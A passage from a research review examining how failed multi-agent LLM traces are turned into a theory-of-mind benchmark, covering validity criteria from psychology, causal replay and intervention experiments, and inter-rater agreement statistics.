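The yield also varies widely by source. MetaGPT with GPT-4o produced 28 CLEAN traces out of 53, while all the other sources together produced 11 out of 189. ChatDev produced none in the 13 traces that Ishfaq and Melo coded before stopping, which left 40 uncoded. Even if those 13 were a random sample, finding no CLEAN traces among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, so the remaining traces may have contained a few usable items.

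In the trial, 4 of the 10 traces from outside AG2 were CLEAN, well above the final 16%. The difference probably comes from the mix of models. The trial pool included 100 MetaGPT traces, which Ishfaq and Melo write came from a single model family, but no family in their table has more than 86. The GPT-4o and Claude traces together total exactly 100, and 32 of them were CLEAN. The full pass added 117 traces from Qwen and CodeLlama, and only four of those were CLEAN.

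### Why the rates do not rank models

Within MetaGPT, 53% of GPT-4o's FC2 traces were CLEAN, compared with 9% of Claude's. The rate is a share of failures, so it depends on how often a model fails in other ways, and the gap does not show that GPT-4o is worse at reasoning about partners. If two models each overlook a partner ten times, but one has 10 other failures and the other has 90, their CLEAN rates will be 50% and 10%.

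A trace must also be coherent for a rater to identify a partner's state. Many of the CodeLlama traces were mostly agents echoing their prompts or repeating the same questions and answers. In 36 of them, the raters found no partner with an identifiable state, even though MetaGPT assigns roles the same way for every model. CodeLlama's rate of zero therefore does not show that it is good at taking its partners into account.

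GPT-4o had fewer FC2 failures than Claude in MetaGPT, so Cemri and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at social reasoning. Ishfaq and Melo warn against ranking models by their CLEAN rates because they did not control the tasks, the contents of the traces or the kinds of failure.

The uneven yield affects what the items can test. MetaGPT supplied 36 of the 39 items, and 28 of those came from GPT-4o. The set therefore consists mostly of mistakes that one older model made while simulating the staff of a software company.

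### Two requirements from tests on people

Psychologists have had a similar problem with their own tests. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests of theory of mind and found that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state, and some do not require representing any mental state at all. They set two requirements for a valid test, which they call mentalizing and non-merging.

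A test meets the mentalizing criterion if participants can get the right answer only by attributing a mental state to someone, not by a simpler process. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recognising joy when someone laughs, which fails the criterion because a person can do it by telling one facial expression from another, without thinking about anyone's mental state.

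Non-merging means the participant has to keep the other person's state apart from their own. Suppose you and your friend both think the remote control is on the sofa. If someone asks you where your friend thinks it is, you will give the right answer even if you only report your own belief.

Some popular tests fail these standards, such as the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people judge someone's emotion from a picture of their eyes. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* explains that people can solve such a task by recognising and categorising what is visible. False-belief tests meet both requirements, as Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees (2026) also note in *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety on theory of mind*. For example, a child who answers the Maxi question from their own knowledge will wrongly say the green cupboard.

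Even for adults, keeping their own knowledge separate from another person's beliefs is a matter of degree. Foulds and colleagues used a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Half the participants learned that her sister then moved it to a red container, while the other half learned only that her sister came into the room. Everyone then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. If the informed half gives a higher estimate for the red container, their own knowledge has influenced their judgement of Vicki. Birch and Bloom found this effect in adults in 2007.

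It is less obvious what non-merging means for a language model, which may have no point of view of its own. Kim and colleagues address this by giving the model more information than one of the characters has. In one conversation, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and the others discuss Linda's golden retriever while she is away. The model reads the whole conversation and has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The right answer is that she does not know, but a model that merges its own information with hers will answer "golden retriever". To test for mentalizing as well, they wrote wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, so that a model cannot succeed by matching words.

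Researchers do not always use the terms "mentalizing" and "theory of mind" consistently. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) brought together experts from several disciplines to agree on a shared vocabulary. Foulds and colleagues report that the paper uses "mentalizing" for the process of attributing mental states and "theory of mind" for the broader theoretical construct that includes it.

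### Three cases from the traces

Psychologists often use a control to check for mentalizing. For example, *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* compared a human and a robot with an object that did not look like a living thing, to see whether a simple reaction to direction could explain the results. A researcher can do a similar check on paper for a trace by rewriting the question without mentioning the partner and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

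In one item, the Supervisor holds account passwords and the Spotify agent has asked for an access token. The item asks which credential the Spotify agent needs and what the Supervisor should provide instead. According to the reference answer, the Spotify agent needs an access token, not an account password. If the question is reworded to leave out the partner agent, as "Which credential does the Spotify service require?", the answer is still a token. The item does not require mentalizing, because anyone who has programmed with online services could guess the answer and anyone else could find it in the Spotify agent's request.

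It doesn't satisfy non-merging either. The Spotify agent thinks it needs a token, and a reader of the trace thinks so too. The Supervisor doesn't do what its partner needs, but answering the question doesn't require the reader to keep two conflicting beliefs apart.

The Supervisor also may not have ignored the request. Cemri and colleagues designed the app agents to ask the Supervisor for the user's credentials. Many online services issue a token to whoever logs in with the right username and password. If the simulated Spotify works this way, looking up the password was a sensible first step towards getting the token. Before listing the passwords, the Supervisor said that it needed to get the token, as the previous section described. If this reading is as plausible as the one Ishfaq and Melo chose, the trace is AMBIGUOUS under their own rules.

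The cron case, in which the Coder wrote hours and minutes where a single number belonged, better meets the non-merging criterion. The question is which format the Coder treats as valid. A reader who knows cron and reports their own belief will answer incorrectly, like the child who says "the green cupboard". But a reader can also copy the format from the Coder's output without attributing any belief to the Coder. The Coder may also have known the right format and made a slip, so the output does not establish that it held a false belief.

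The reference answer adds that the Tester should check the format of the field before testing whether the job runs on time. This part mainly requires technical knowledge, because the answer would be the same if the question were simply "What should you check first in this cron line?" It is also unclear what the Tester got wrong. If it shared the Coder's mistaken belief about the format, the problem was that neither agent knew cron well enough, and thinking harder about the Coder would not have helped.

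Ishfaq and Melo rejected the ChatDev case, in which the Programmer ignored a requirement that the program run from the command line. ChatDev's gui_design setting pushed the work towards a graphical interface, so the Programmer may have been following the framework's instructions rather than overlooking the requirement. Ishfaq and Melo were right to code the trace as AMBIGUOUS. Even without the setting, it would have made a weak item, because a reader could find the requirement in the text.

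However, raters can exclude only the other causes they notice. A prompt that told the Tester to check only the program's behaviour would explain the cron failure just as well as a misjudgment of the Coder, and so would a message that had dropped out of an agent's context. A CLEAN code therefore means only that the raters found no other cause. Ruling out other causes requires experiments in which the team is run again with one thing changed.

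### Whether the criteria secure the two requirements

A test can meet all four criteria without requiring mentalizing. Criterion (a) ensures that the partner has a state to attribute, and (b) ensures that the original agent did not take proper account of it. Neither prevents a reader from answering the question in some simpler way than mentalizing.

Criteria (c) and (d) may make this problem worse. They favour cases with strong evidence in the trace and a clear answer. A case meets both criteria most easily when the partner has said outright what it needs, but that leaves less for a reader to infer. In the conversation about Linda's dog, by contrast, no one mentions that Kailey doesn't know the breed, so the reader has to work it out from her absence.

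The criteria do not include non-merging. A false-belief test involves two points of view, the participant's and the character's, but an item cut from a trace involves three: the agent that acted, its partner, and the model that answers the question. Criterion (b) concerns the acting agent and its partner. Non-merging concerns the partner and the answering model, and nothing in the criteria requires their beliefs to differ. The cron item satisfies non-merging because the Coder happened to be wrong about a fact that the answering model may know.

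The source of the traces may also limit how often such differences occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each system behind MAST share a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that directs them. It presents a separate taxonomy for agents that work for different people or organisations and have private information, including some failure modes that can arise only between such agents. Agents that share a workspace can still know different things, as the Supervisor and the app agents in AppWorld do, but AppWorld supplied only two of the 39 items.

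When researchers design a task themselves, they can guarantee the difference. In one three-agent household task from *EnactToM*, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet but may not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but may not enter the room it is in. Agent 2 knows neither location. Each agent can send only one message, so agent 0 has to use its message to tell a partner which cabinet to use. To work this out, agent 0 has to consider what its partners know as well as what it knows about the house, because the message would be wasted if they already knew the cabinet.

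Real failures could meet the same standard if raters also required that the partner's state differ from the facts available to the reader, and that this difference not be spelled out in the trace. The failed phone logins might qualify if the trace shows the Phone Agent reading the username format and the Supervisor never receiving it. The test question could then be which username the Supervisor will try next. A reader who assumes the Supervisor knows what the reader knows will give a username in the right format, even though the Supervisor has no way of knowing that format. This criterion would probably leave far fewer than 39 items.

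### The case for a looser standard

Claiming that a model attributes mental states requires a strict test, but a developer who wants a team of agents to finish its work does not need to make that claim. If the Supervisor ignores a request, the run goes worse whether or not a psychologist would accept the request as a test of theory of mind, so an item that teaches the Supervisor to respond is useful.

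Non-merging would also exclude many situations that matter to teams. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents that change the same image-saving code in a program. One makes the images editable and the other adds backups. Their changes may clash unless each understands the other's goals and plans. This can happen even if neither has a false belief and they agree on every fact about the code. Each agent needs to find out its partner's plan and write code that fits it.

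Research on people also gives some support to a looser standard. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) argue that someone can track what others perceive, know and believe, within limits, without representing those states as such, and that this "minimal theory of mind" can explain success on many false-belief tasks. If so, passing a strict test doesn't prove that a person has a full concept of belief, and tracking a partner in this simpler way may be enough for much everyday cooperation.

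If the standard admitted any useful question, a teamwork benchmark would end up testing knowledge of cron. A reasonable minimum is that the right action must change when only the partner's state changes. The Spotify item meets this condition because if the Spotify agent already had a token and lacked only the name of a playlist, the Supervisor should send the name, even though the service and the passwords would be the same.

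The cron item fails this criterion. If the Coder knew the correct format but mistyped the line, the line would still be wrong and the Tester should still check it. Asking what the Tester should tell the Coder would repair the item, because a Coder with a false belief needs an explanation of the format, while one that made a typo only needs to be told which line to fix.

The choice of standard therefore changes which items belong in the benchmark. The Spotify item fails non-merging but passes the looser condition, while the cron item does the reverse. The looser condition seems better for teamwork. Ishfaq and Melo say their items test "partner-state reasoning", and that term suits the looser condition better than the "Theory-of-Mind Benchmark" of their title.

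But a benchmark made up only of cases like the Spotify one would miss an important skill. An agent could do well on it by reading its messages and answering every request. The Phone Agent received no request, because the Supervisor did not know there was a username format to ask about. To help there, an agent has to notice that its partner doesn't know something it knows, which is the difference between its own and its partner's mental states that non-merging requires.

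## Experiments that show whether partner knowledge was the cause

A log can show that an agent overlooked what its partner knew, but not that this made the run fail. The team might have failed anyway, or the agent might have made the same mistake with its partner's state spelled out. To find out, a researcher has to run the team again, or part of it, with something changed. Six checks help, and each answers a different question:

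- **Access.** Did the acting agent's own context contain evidence of the partner's state?
- **Disclosure.** Does the failure go away if someone tells the agent that state?
- **Solo competence.** Can one agent do the whole task alone?
- **Repetition.** Does the failure happen again from the same point with nothing changed?
- **Replay.** Does the run succeed if someone changes one step and lets the team carry on?
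- **Partner swap.** Does the agent act differently when the partner's state changes and the right action changes with it?

### Access and disclosure

If a partner's request never reached an agent's context, the agent could not have taken it into account, and the fault lies with the software that passes messages. To check this, a researcher needs the exact prompt the agent received at the step being examined. The trace is not enough, because a message can appear there and still have dropped out of the agent's context.

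Even when the evidence is in its context, an agent may not recognise what it implies about its partner. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models read an account of two agents moving around a house. Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, correctly reported 96% of the objects' locations but only 42% of what each agent had learned about them. When the researchers pointed out which evidence each agent had received, its accuracy about the agents' beliefs rose from 63% to 91%. The smaller 4B version improved only from 49% to 60%.

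Disclosure goes further by giving the agent the partner's state outright. In the same study, models coordinated the two agents through household tasks, with or without a correct list of what each agent believed. The list raised Qwen3.5-27B from 22 to 30 completed tasks out of 40. The 9B version went from 2 to 1, although it answered 216 of 218 simple questions correctly when it had such a list. In 35 of its 40 runs, with or without the list, it never assigned anyone a job. So when disclosure doesn't help, the agent may still have misjudged its partner, but a second problem may have kept it from benefiting from the correct information.

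When disclosure helps, the added text may have worked only as a reminder. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they know about others only when the situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. A sentence about the partner makes it look like one, even if the agent already had the information. To control for this, a researcher can instead add a true sentence about the partner that has no bearing on the decision. If that helps just as much, the agent needed a reminder to consider its partner rather than the disclosed information.

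With agents trained to play games, researchers can instead remove the partner information. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) computes an internal signal about its partner's state. When the researchers set this signal to zero and changed nothing else, the agent coordinated less well. Coordination fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of the agent's sight, as expected if the signal made up for what the agent couldn't see.

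### Solo competence and missing facts

Disclosure can also solve more of the task than the researcher intended. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. In one, four agents choose between three places to take refuge. All four know that two of the places have shelter or supplies. Only one agent knows that a dam is about to release water, and only one other agent knows that a fire is blocking a truck that was heading for the tunnel. The shared facts favour a wrong choice, so the agents have to pool what they know to choose correctly.

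Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups did so 30.1% of the time. Khatua and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for pairs of programmers. This kind of comparison shows that the models could make the decision with all the facts, but not which part of working together went wrong. The solo figure is also high partly because the researchers kept most of the tasks only if GPT-4.1 could usually solve them alone.

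To narrow down the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent state all the information it had in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them, and their difficulty was in sharing them.

Forced sharing doesn't show that the agents had kept quiet because they misjudged what the others knew, since it removes any need to think about the others. Telling the agents only that their information differed is closer to disclosing a partner's state, and it raised accuracy from 23% to 37% on three tasks. A fixed procedure required each agent to share one or two facts and give a reason against the current favourite before the group decided. It raised accuracy to 80% on the 18 tasks, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. These are 2025 models, and the best of them, Gemini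 2.5 Pro, reached 67% in groups without any such help.

### Repetition

Language models produce text partly at random, so a single failure may be bad luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 200 web tasks once in each of three frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) and kept 536 failures. When they reran each failed task three times from the start, the same failure came back in 68% of the reruns, but it came back all three times in only 41% of the cases. The three reruns solved just 6.9% of the cases, so most of the runs that escaped the original failure must have failed in some other way.

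The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. All the runs used temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that hosted models still vary at this setting because small rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests.

A rerun from the start also changes the steps that led to the mistake. Luan and colleagues therefore built SymTrace, which restarts the team, feeds it the recorded model and tool responses until it reaches the step in question, and then lets it run freely. With SymTrace, the same failure recurred in 81% of attempts. The improvement over full reruns was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps, and 26 points when it could reuse nine or more.

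A persistent failure has a stable cause, but that cause could just as easily be an unclear prompt or a missing tool as a misjudged partner. An intermittent failure may still come from how the agent reasons about its partner, if it considers its partner only some of the time.

### Replay

Replay changes one step and lets the run continue. Because some runs recover by themselves, the result means little without a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, have the agent repeat its original action at the same step, as a placebo, and subtract how often that works:

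$$\text{causal repair}=\bar Y(t,a')-\bar Y(t,a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the original action at step $t$, $a'$ is its replacement, and $\bar Y$ is the share of continuations that succeed after a given action. Each action had five continuations.

One study tested this on single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, whose state the software can restore exactly. The study included only stable failures, in which repeating the agent's own action at an early checkpoint led to success 3.5% of the time on average. Repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success in 27.7% of continuations, so the control has to repeat the action at the same step where the change is made.

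A successful replay identifies a step where a different action could have saved the run, and there may be several such steps. In one run, an agent had sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation for late deliveries. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, which raised the number of successful continuations from one of five to all five. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number from none to three of five. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original amount.

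Luan and colleagues compared targeted changes with resampling on their 536 failures. For the targeted changes, fixed rules and a judge model look for a step with visible symptoms, such as repeated actions without progress or a plan that doesn't match what the agent did. SymTrace then rebuilds the run up to that step and adds an instruction suited to the symptom.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
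|---|---|---|
| Run again from the start | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Run again after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Run again with a critic's feedback | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a suspicious step with a targeted instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

One targeted attempt repaired about 20% of the failures, nearly three times as many as three fresh runs did. Only the targeted method involved choosing the right step and adding an instruction, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two. The symptoms also don't distinguish a misjudged partner from other causes, so the 20% is not an estimate of how many failures came from poor theory of mind.

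A successful rerun may not have fixed the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the team couldn't extract the weather records. In a full rerun, the team gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns.

A change can also fail because the team doesn't carry it out. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edited the coordinating agent's plan or instructions at a suspected step and continued the run from there three times. Depending on the tasks, this confirmed 15 to 35% of the hypotheses about what had gone wrong, refuted 14 to 24%, and left 29 to 67% inconclusive. In one case, a web-browsing agent was told to jump to the end of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. *DoVer* also counts a hypothesis as confirmed when two of the three runs succeed, and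 doesn't subtract how often the original instruction would have worked.

If researchers replace an agent's mistaken action with the right one, a success shows only that the action mattered, not whether partner knowledge caused the mistake. Shah's software can also edit the agent's history or replace a tool's output, so that the agent still has to choose the action itself. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation and replays the user's later messages as recorded. In a team, this method would isolate the effect on one agent, but a real partner might have answered the changed message differently.

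Some methods predict the outcome of a corrected run instead of rerunning the task. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model generate a corrected trace and simulate how it would end. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the later steps where software can execute them and otherwise predicts the result. Predictions take little compute and can help choose which steps to test, but they depend on the same interpretation of the log that the test is supposed to check.

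### Finding the step where the run was lost

A rater who picks the mistaken step may pick the one where the mistake became visible. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where a single coding agent's chance of success actually fell. They define the value of a history $h_t$, meaning everything up to step $t$, as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with its remaining steps:

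$$V(h_t)=\Pr[\text{success}\mid h_t],\qquad \Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

The drop $\Delta_t$ is the chance of success lost at step $t$. On a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

To estimate these values, the researchers reran the agent's recorded commands and checked that each output matched the original. They continued the run eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell sharply between two of these points, they tested the steps between them and added more continuations. A complete curve took about 331 continuations.

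The researchers then asked four leading models to name the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the models named, the measured chance of success did not fall. With about 16 continuations on each side of a step, a small drop could easily go unnoticed, but large drops were clearly rare. Results were similar for a second, weaker coding agent.

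The decisive step typically came a little over a quarter of the way through the run, and most often the agent was just reading at that point. In one run, the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded; after it, none did. The judge models tended to pick a later step as decisive, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis or acted on it.

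In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for most of the loss. In simulated repeats, even the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The method also needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves, because a step can't lower a chance of success that is already zero. The researchers took their failures from tasks that the agent solved two to six times in eight tries, and only 21 of the 150 tasks met that condition.

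These figures come from single agents and may not carry over to teams. If they do, they matter for Ishfaq and Melo's method, which cuts each trace at the mistaken action. By then an agent may already have formed its wrong idea of its partner, and a good answer to the test question might come too late to save the run.

### Partner swap

The previous section proposed a minimum for a useful item, which is that the right action must change when only the partner's state changes. Riemer and colleagues offer a way to measure how strongly a task meets this condition. Draw two partners at random from those the task may contain, work out the best way to play with one of them, and then play that way with the other:

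$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,\pi',\,\pi''}\!\left[\frac{\Delta_{\text{Functional}}(s,\pi'^{*},\pi'',T)}{T}\right]$$

Here $\pi'$ and $\pi''$ are the two partners, $\pi'^{*}$ is the best response to $\pi'$, $s$ is the starting situation, and $T$ is the number of rounds. The result is the average regret per round from playing as if one had a different partner.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that each possible partner always plays the same move and that $\pi'$ plays rock. The best response is paper. If $\pi''$ also plays rock, paper wins every round and the regret is 0. If $\pi''$ plays paper, the player ties and earns 0 where scissors would have earned 1, so the regret is 1. If $\pi''$ plays scissors, the player loses and earns −1 where rock would have earned 1, so the regret is 2. The three cases are equally likely, so the average regret is 1.0. A task with an average regret of 0 has one way of playing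 that suits every partner, so success at it can't show that an agent takes its partner into account.

A task can appear to test whether a model tracks what other agents know when it rarely does. Yin and colleagues had models schedule meetings for five agents who had received different updates to one another's calendars. For each agent, the model had to find the best schedule given what that agent knew. In 466 of 485 cases, the best schedule for the real calendars was just as good given the agent's knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 81% of all the cases but only 10 of the other 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 19.

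To test an agent rather than a task, a researcher runs the agent with both an informed partner and an uninformed one, because an agent that assumes everyone is uninformed will pass whenever the partner is uninformed. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models sometimes apply false-belief reasoning to characters whose beliefs are true.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) varies what a teammate knows, for example by having the teammate leave the room before something changes, and scores the action the model chooses. Some models that answer without extended reasoning matched people on this task but failed to recognise when they themselves lacked knowledge. An agent that doesn't ask its partner a question may therefore have misjudged its own knowledge rather than its partner's. To test for that, a researcher would have to vary what the agent itself knows.

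An agent that behaves the same way after a swap may also have noticed the change and carried on with its plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in the kitchen game Overcooked, where partners change what they are doing partway through. It counts the decisions where an agent has correctly estimated its partner's current job but chooses or continues a job that doesn't complement it. The paper's agent replans when its partner does something unlikely under the agent's current estimate, and this greatly reduced such decisions. A swap therefore works best when the experimenter also asks the agent what it thinks its partner is doing.

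### The six checks on an invented case

In a hypothetical example, two agents have to order paper from an online shop. Vault keeps the passwords, and Buyer places the order. Vault sends Buyer the shop's password. When the password expires, Vault resets it and writes, "You can log in now." Buyer tries the old password until the shop locks the account. The team's rules allow Vault to send a password only to an agent that doesn't already have it. A rater would probably conclude that Vault overlooked what Buyer knew.

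| Check | New run | Result that supports the rater | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Recover Vault's prompt at the moment it wrote the message | It shows the old password going to the Buyer and the later reset | The earlier message had dropped out |
| Disclosure | Tell Vault that the Buyer has only the old password | Vault sends the new one | Vault still leaves it out |
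| Solo competence | Give one agent both jobs | It completes the order | It can't log in either |
| Repetition | Have Vault write the message 20 times | It nearly always leaves the password out | It usually includes it |
| Replay | Put the new password in the message and continue | The order goes through | The order still fails |
| Partner swap | Let the Buyer see the new password before Vault writes | Vault writes the same message in both versions | Vault sends the password only when the Buyer lacks it |

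The results are most useful in combination. Suppose the corrected message leads to a completed order in 17 of 20 continuations and the original message in 2. The omission clearly mattered. But if Vault still leaves out the password after disclosure, it may have misread the rule as forbidding it to send passwords at all. In that case, it would have written the same message even if it had understood the Buyer perfectly.

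Or suppose disclosure works in 16 of 20 runs, but an instruction to reread the message before sending it works in 15. This suggests Vault could work out what the Buyer needed from the information it already had, so the failure looks more like carelessness than ignorance of the Buyer's state. A developer would fix it with the general instruction, and a benchmark designer should hesitate to call the scenario a test of theory of mind.

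### Why many public traces cannot be rerun

Running the original and four changed versions 20 times each would take 3,900 runs for the 39 CLEAN traces in ToMAS. The greater difficulty is that most of these checks need more than the published record. Ma and colleagues found that the logs released with MAST and with Who&When, another public set of failures, could not be replayed because they contain only the agents' messages. A replay also needs the state of each agent and its tools at every step. They had to add checkpoints to two frameworks and collect new failures. With AG2, they ran 2,400 mathematics problems to obtain 214 failures.

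Good records don't guarantee an exact replay. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct 74% of their runs, and the rest printed values that changed between executions. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's server refused a request it had answered in the original run. Shah found that a model run locally repeats its output exactly with a fixed random seed, but hosted models may not. If the provider has withdrawn the model version, a new run can test only whether the successor makes the same mistake.

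A researcher who has the agent's full prompt and access to the same model can still run some of these experiments without restoring the environment. They can regenerate the agent's next message with the prompt unchanged, with the partner's state added, or with that state altered. This covers access, repetition, disclosure and the partner swap for a single step. Testing whether a better message would have made the run succeed requires the rest of the team to act on it.

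## Agreement between the people and models who label failures

Few public traces can be rerun, so most judgements about them depend on someone reading the log. If two careful readers disagree about what went wrong, a test item built from that trace reflects one reader's opinion. Researchers check how often this happens by having several raters label the same traces separately and measuring how closely their labels match.

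### Kappa and its relatives

Raw agreement can be high for an uninteresting reason. If two raters each mark nine traces in ten as failures, at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

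Fleiss' kappa works for three or more raters and computes chance agreement from all their pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement. It allows for traces that some raters skipped, and it can count a small disagreement, such as two raters naming neighbouring steps, as less serious than a large one.

The same raw agreement can give different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how common each label is. Three annotators labeled the 536 failed runs of Luan and colleagues. On average, two annotators agreed 94% of the time, both about the type of event where a failure began and about whether the run had broken a constraint. Fleiss' kappa is 0.81 for event types but 0.70 for broken constraints, because chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement on event types and 80% on constraints. Kappas from studies with different labels are therefore only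 roughly comparable.

### The ToMAS trial

Ishfaq and Melo tested their four codes on 18 traces. The first author and the supervisor each coded all of them:

| First author's code | Supervisor: CLEAN | Supervisor: AMBIGUOUS | Supervisor: NOT CONVERTIBLE | Supervisor: STRUCTURAL MISMATCH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AMBIGUOUS | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| NOT CONVERTIBLE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
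| STRUCTURAL MISMATCH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 18 |

They agreed on 17 of the 18 traces, or 94.4%. To get the chance term, multiply the two raters' totals for each code, add the products and divide by the square of the number of traces:

$$p_e=\frac{4\cdot 4+5\cdot 4+1\cdot 2+8\cdot 8}{18^2}=\frac{102}{324}\approx 0.315$$

$$\kappa=\frac{0.944-0.315}{1-0.315}\approx 0.92$$

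Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also 0.92 on this table. Ishfaq and Melo call the result "almost perfect", a term from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977.

Kappa depends heavily on which traces were in the trial. All eight structural mismatches came from AG2's mathematics runs, and a rater can code such mismatches without judging what any agent knew or intended. The raters agreed on nine of the other ten traces. With chance agreement at 0.38, kappa for those ten falls to 0.84. A rough 95% interval is 0.54 to 1, which is optimistic because the usual formula assumes a larger sample. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.68.

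The most important decision in building a benchmark is whether a trace is CLEAN, because only CLEAN traces become items. The raters agreed completely on this decision, but only four traces were CLEAN. Ten traces needed judgement, and finding no disagreements among them is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 26%.

The trial also had a very different mix of codes from the main coding. NOT CONVERTIBLE was the final code for two of the 18 trial traces, but for 146 of the 242 that followed. Most of the main work was therefore telling CLEAN traces from NOT CONVERTIBLE ones. In the trial, only six traces ended up in one of those groups after at least one rater had placed them there. The 36 structural mismatches among the CodeLlama runs were also a new kind of case, because they came from incoherent text rather than the system's design.

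Ishfaq and Melo report no second rater for the 242 traces. The two people in the trial also worked on the same project, so they may have shared an understanding of the criteria that isn't in the written rubric. Outsiders with only the rubric might agree less often.

The reference answers had even less checking, since the first author wrote all 28 for the held-out set and no second person reviewed them. Two raters who agree that a trace is CLEAN could also still disagree about its reference answer. For example, either agent could have prevented the failed phone logins described earlier, so the raters could write incompatible items for that trace.

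### The labels underneath

ToMAS filters traces that already have an FC2 label, and these labels are sometimes wrong. The three experts who refined the MAST definitions labeled five traces in each of three rounds and spent about ten hours in total resolving their disagreements. Cemri and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.88 for the final rounds.

This shows that three experts who had argued through the difficult cases came to use the definitions in nearly the same way, but it is weaker evidence about how a newcomer would use them. The experts also stopped only once their agreement was high, which tends to inflate the last figure somewhat.

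A kappa of 0.79 from the same paper is the better test, although the paper describes it in two ways. The introduction mentions it directly after the model annotator's score, as if it measured the model too. The methods section explicitly attributes it to an additional round of human labeling, on two systems and two benchmarks not used to build the taxonomy. It almost certainly measures agreement between people. Cemri and colleagues released 21 traces that three experts had each labeled, six more than the 15 from the earlier rounds. The 0.79 therefore appears to come from six traces, which the experts labeled without changing the definitions further.

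Most of the dataset, however, has labels only from the o1 model, whose kappa against the experts was 0.77. Its precision was 0.83, meaning the experts agreed with 83% of the failures it reported. Its recall was 0.77, so it missed 23% of the failures the experts found. The model got these scores with examples of human labels in its prompt. With the definitions alone, its kappa was 0.58.

The paper also gives the model's accuracy as 94%, which is less impressive than it looks next to 0.77. The three scores together imply that a typical failure mode is present in only about 16% of traces, so an annotator that never reported any failure would be about 84% accurate, with a kappa of 0.

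Another reason for caution is that the traces used to validate o1 came from the experts' own labeling rounds, so there were at most 21 of them. The scores are also all averages over the whole taxonomy, with no separate figure for FC2. Cemri and colleagues warn that some failure modes with similar symptoms tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and that an automated annotator may confuse their causes. FC2 could therefore be harder to label than average, since several different causes can leave an agent without information it needed.

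### How errors in the two layers combine

A failure becomes a benchmark item only if o1 labels it and a person then judges that it meets the ToMAS criteria. Suppose 100 failures in the dataset would make good items, and o1's overall scores hold for them. o1 would label 77. If the person recognises 90% of the suitable traces, about 69 become items. Of the 31 lost, the 23 that o1 missed are lost permanently, because nobody reviews the traces it didn't label.

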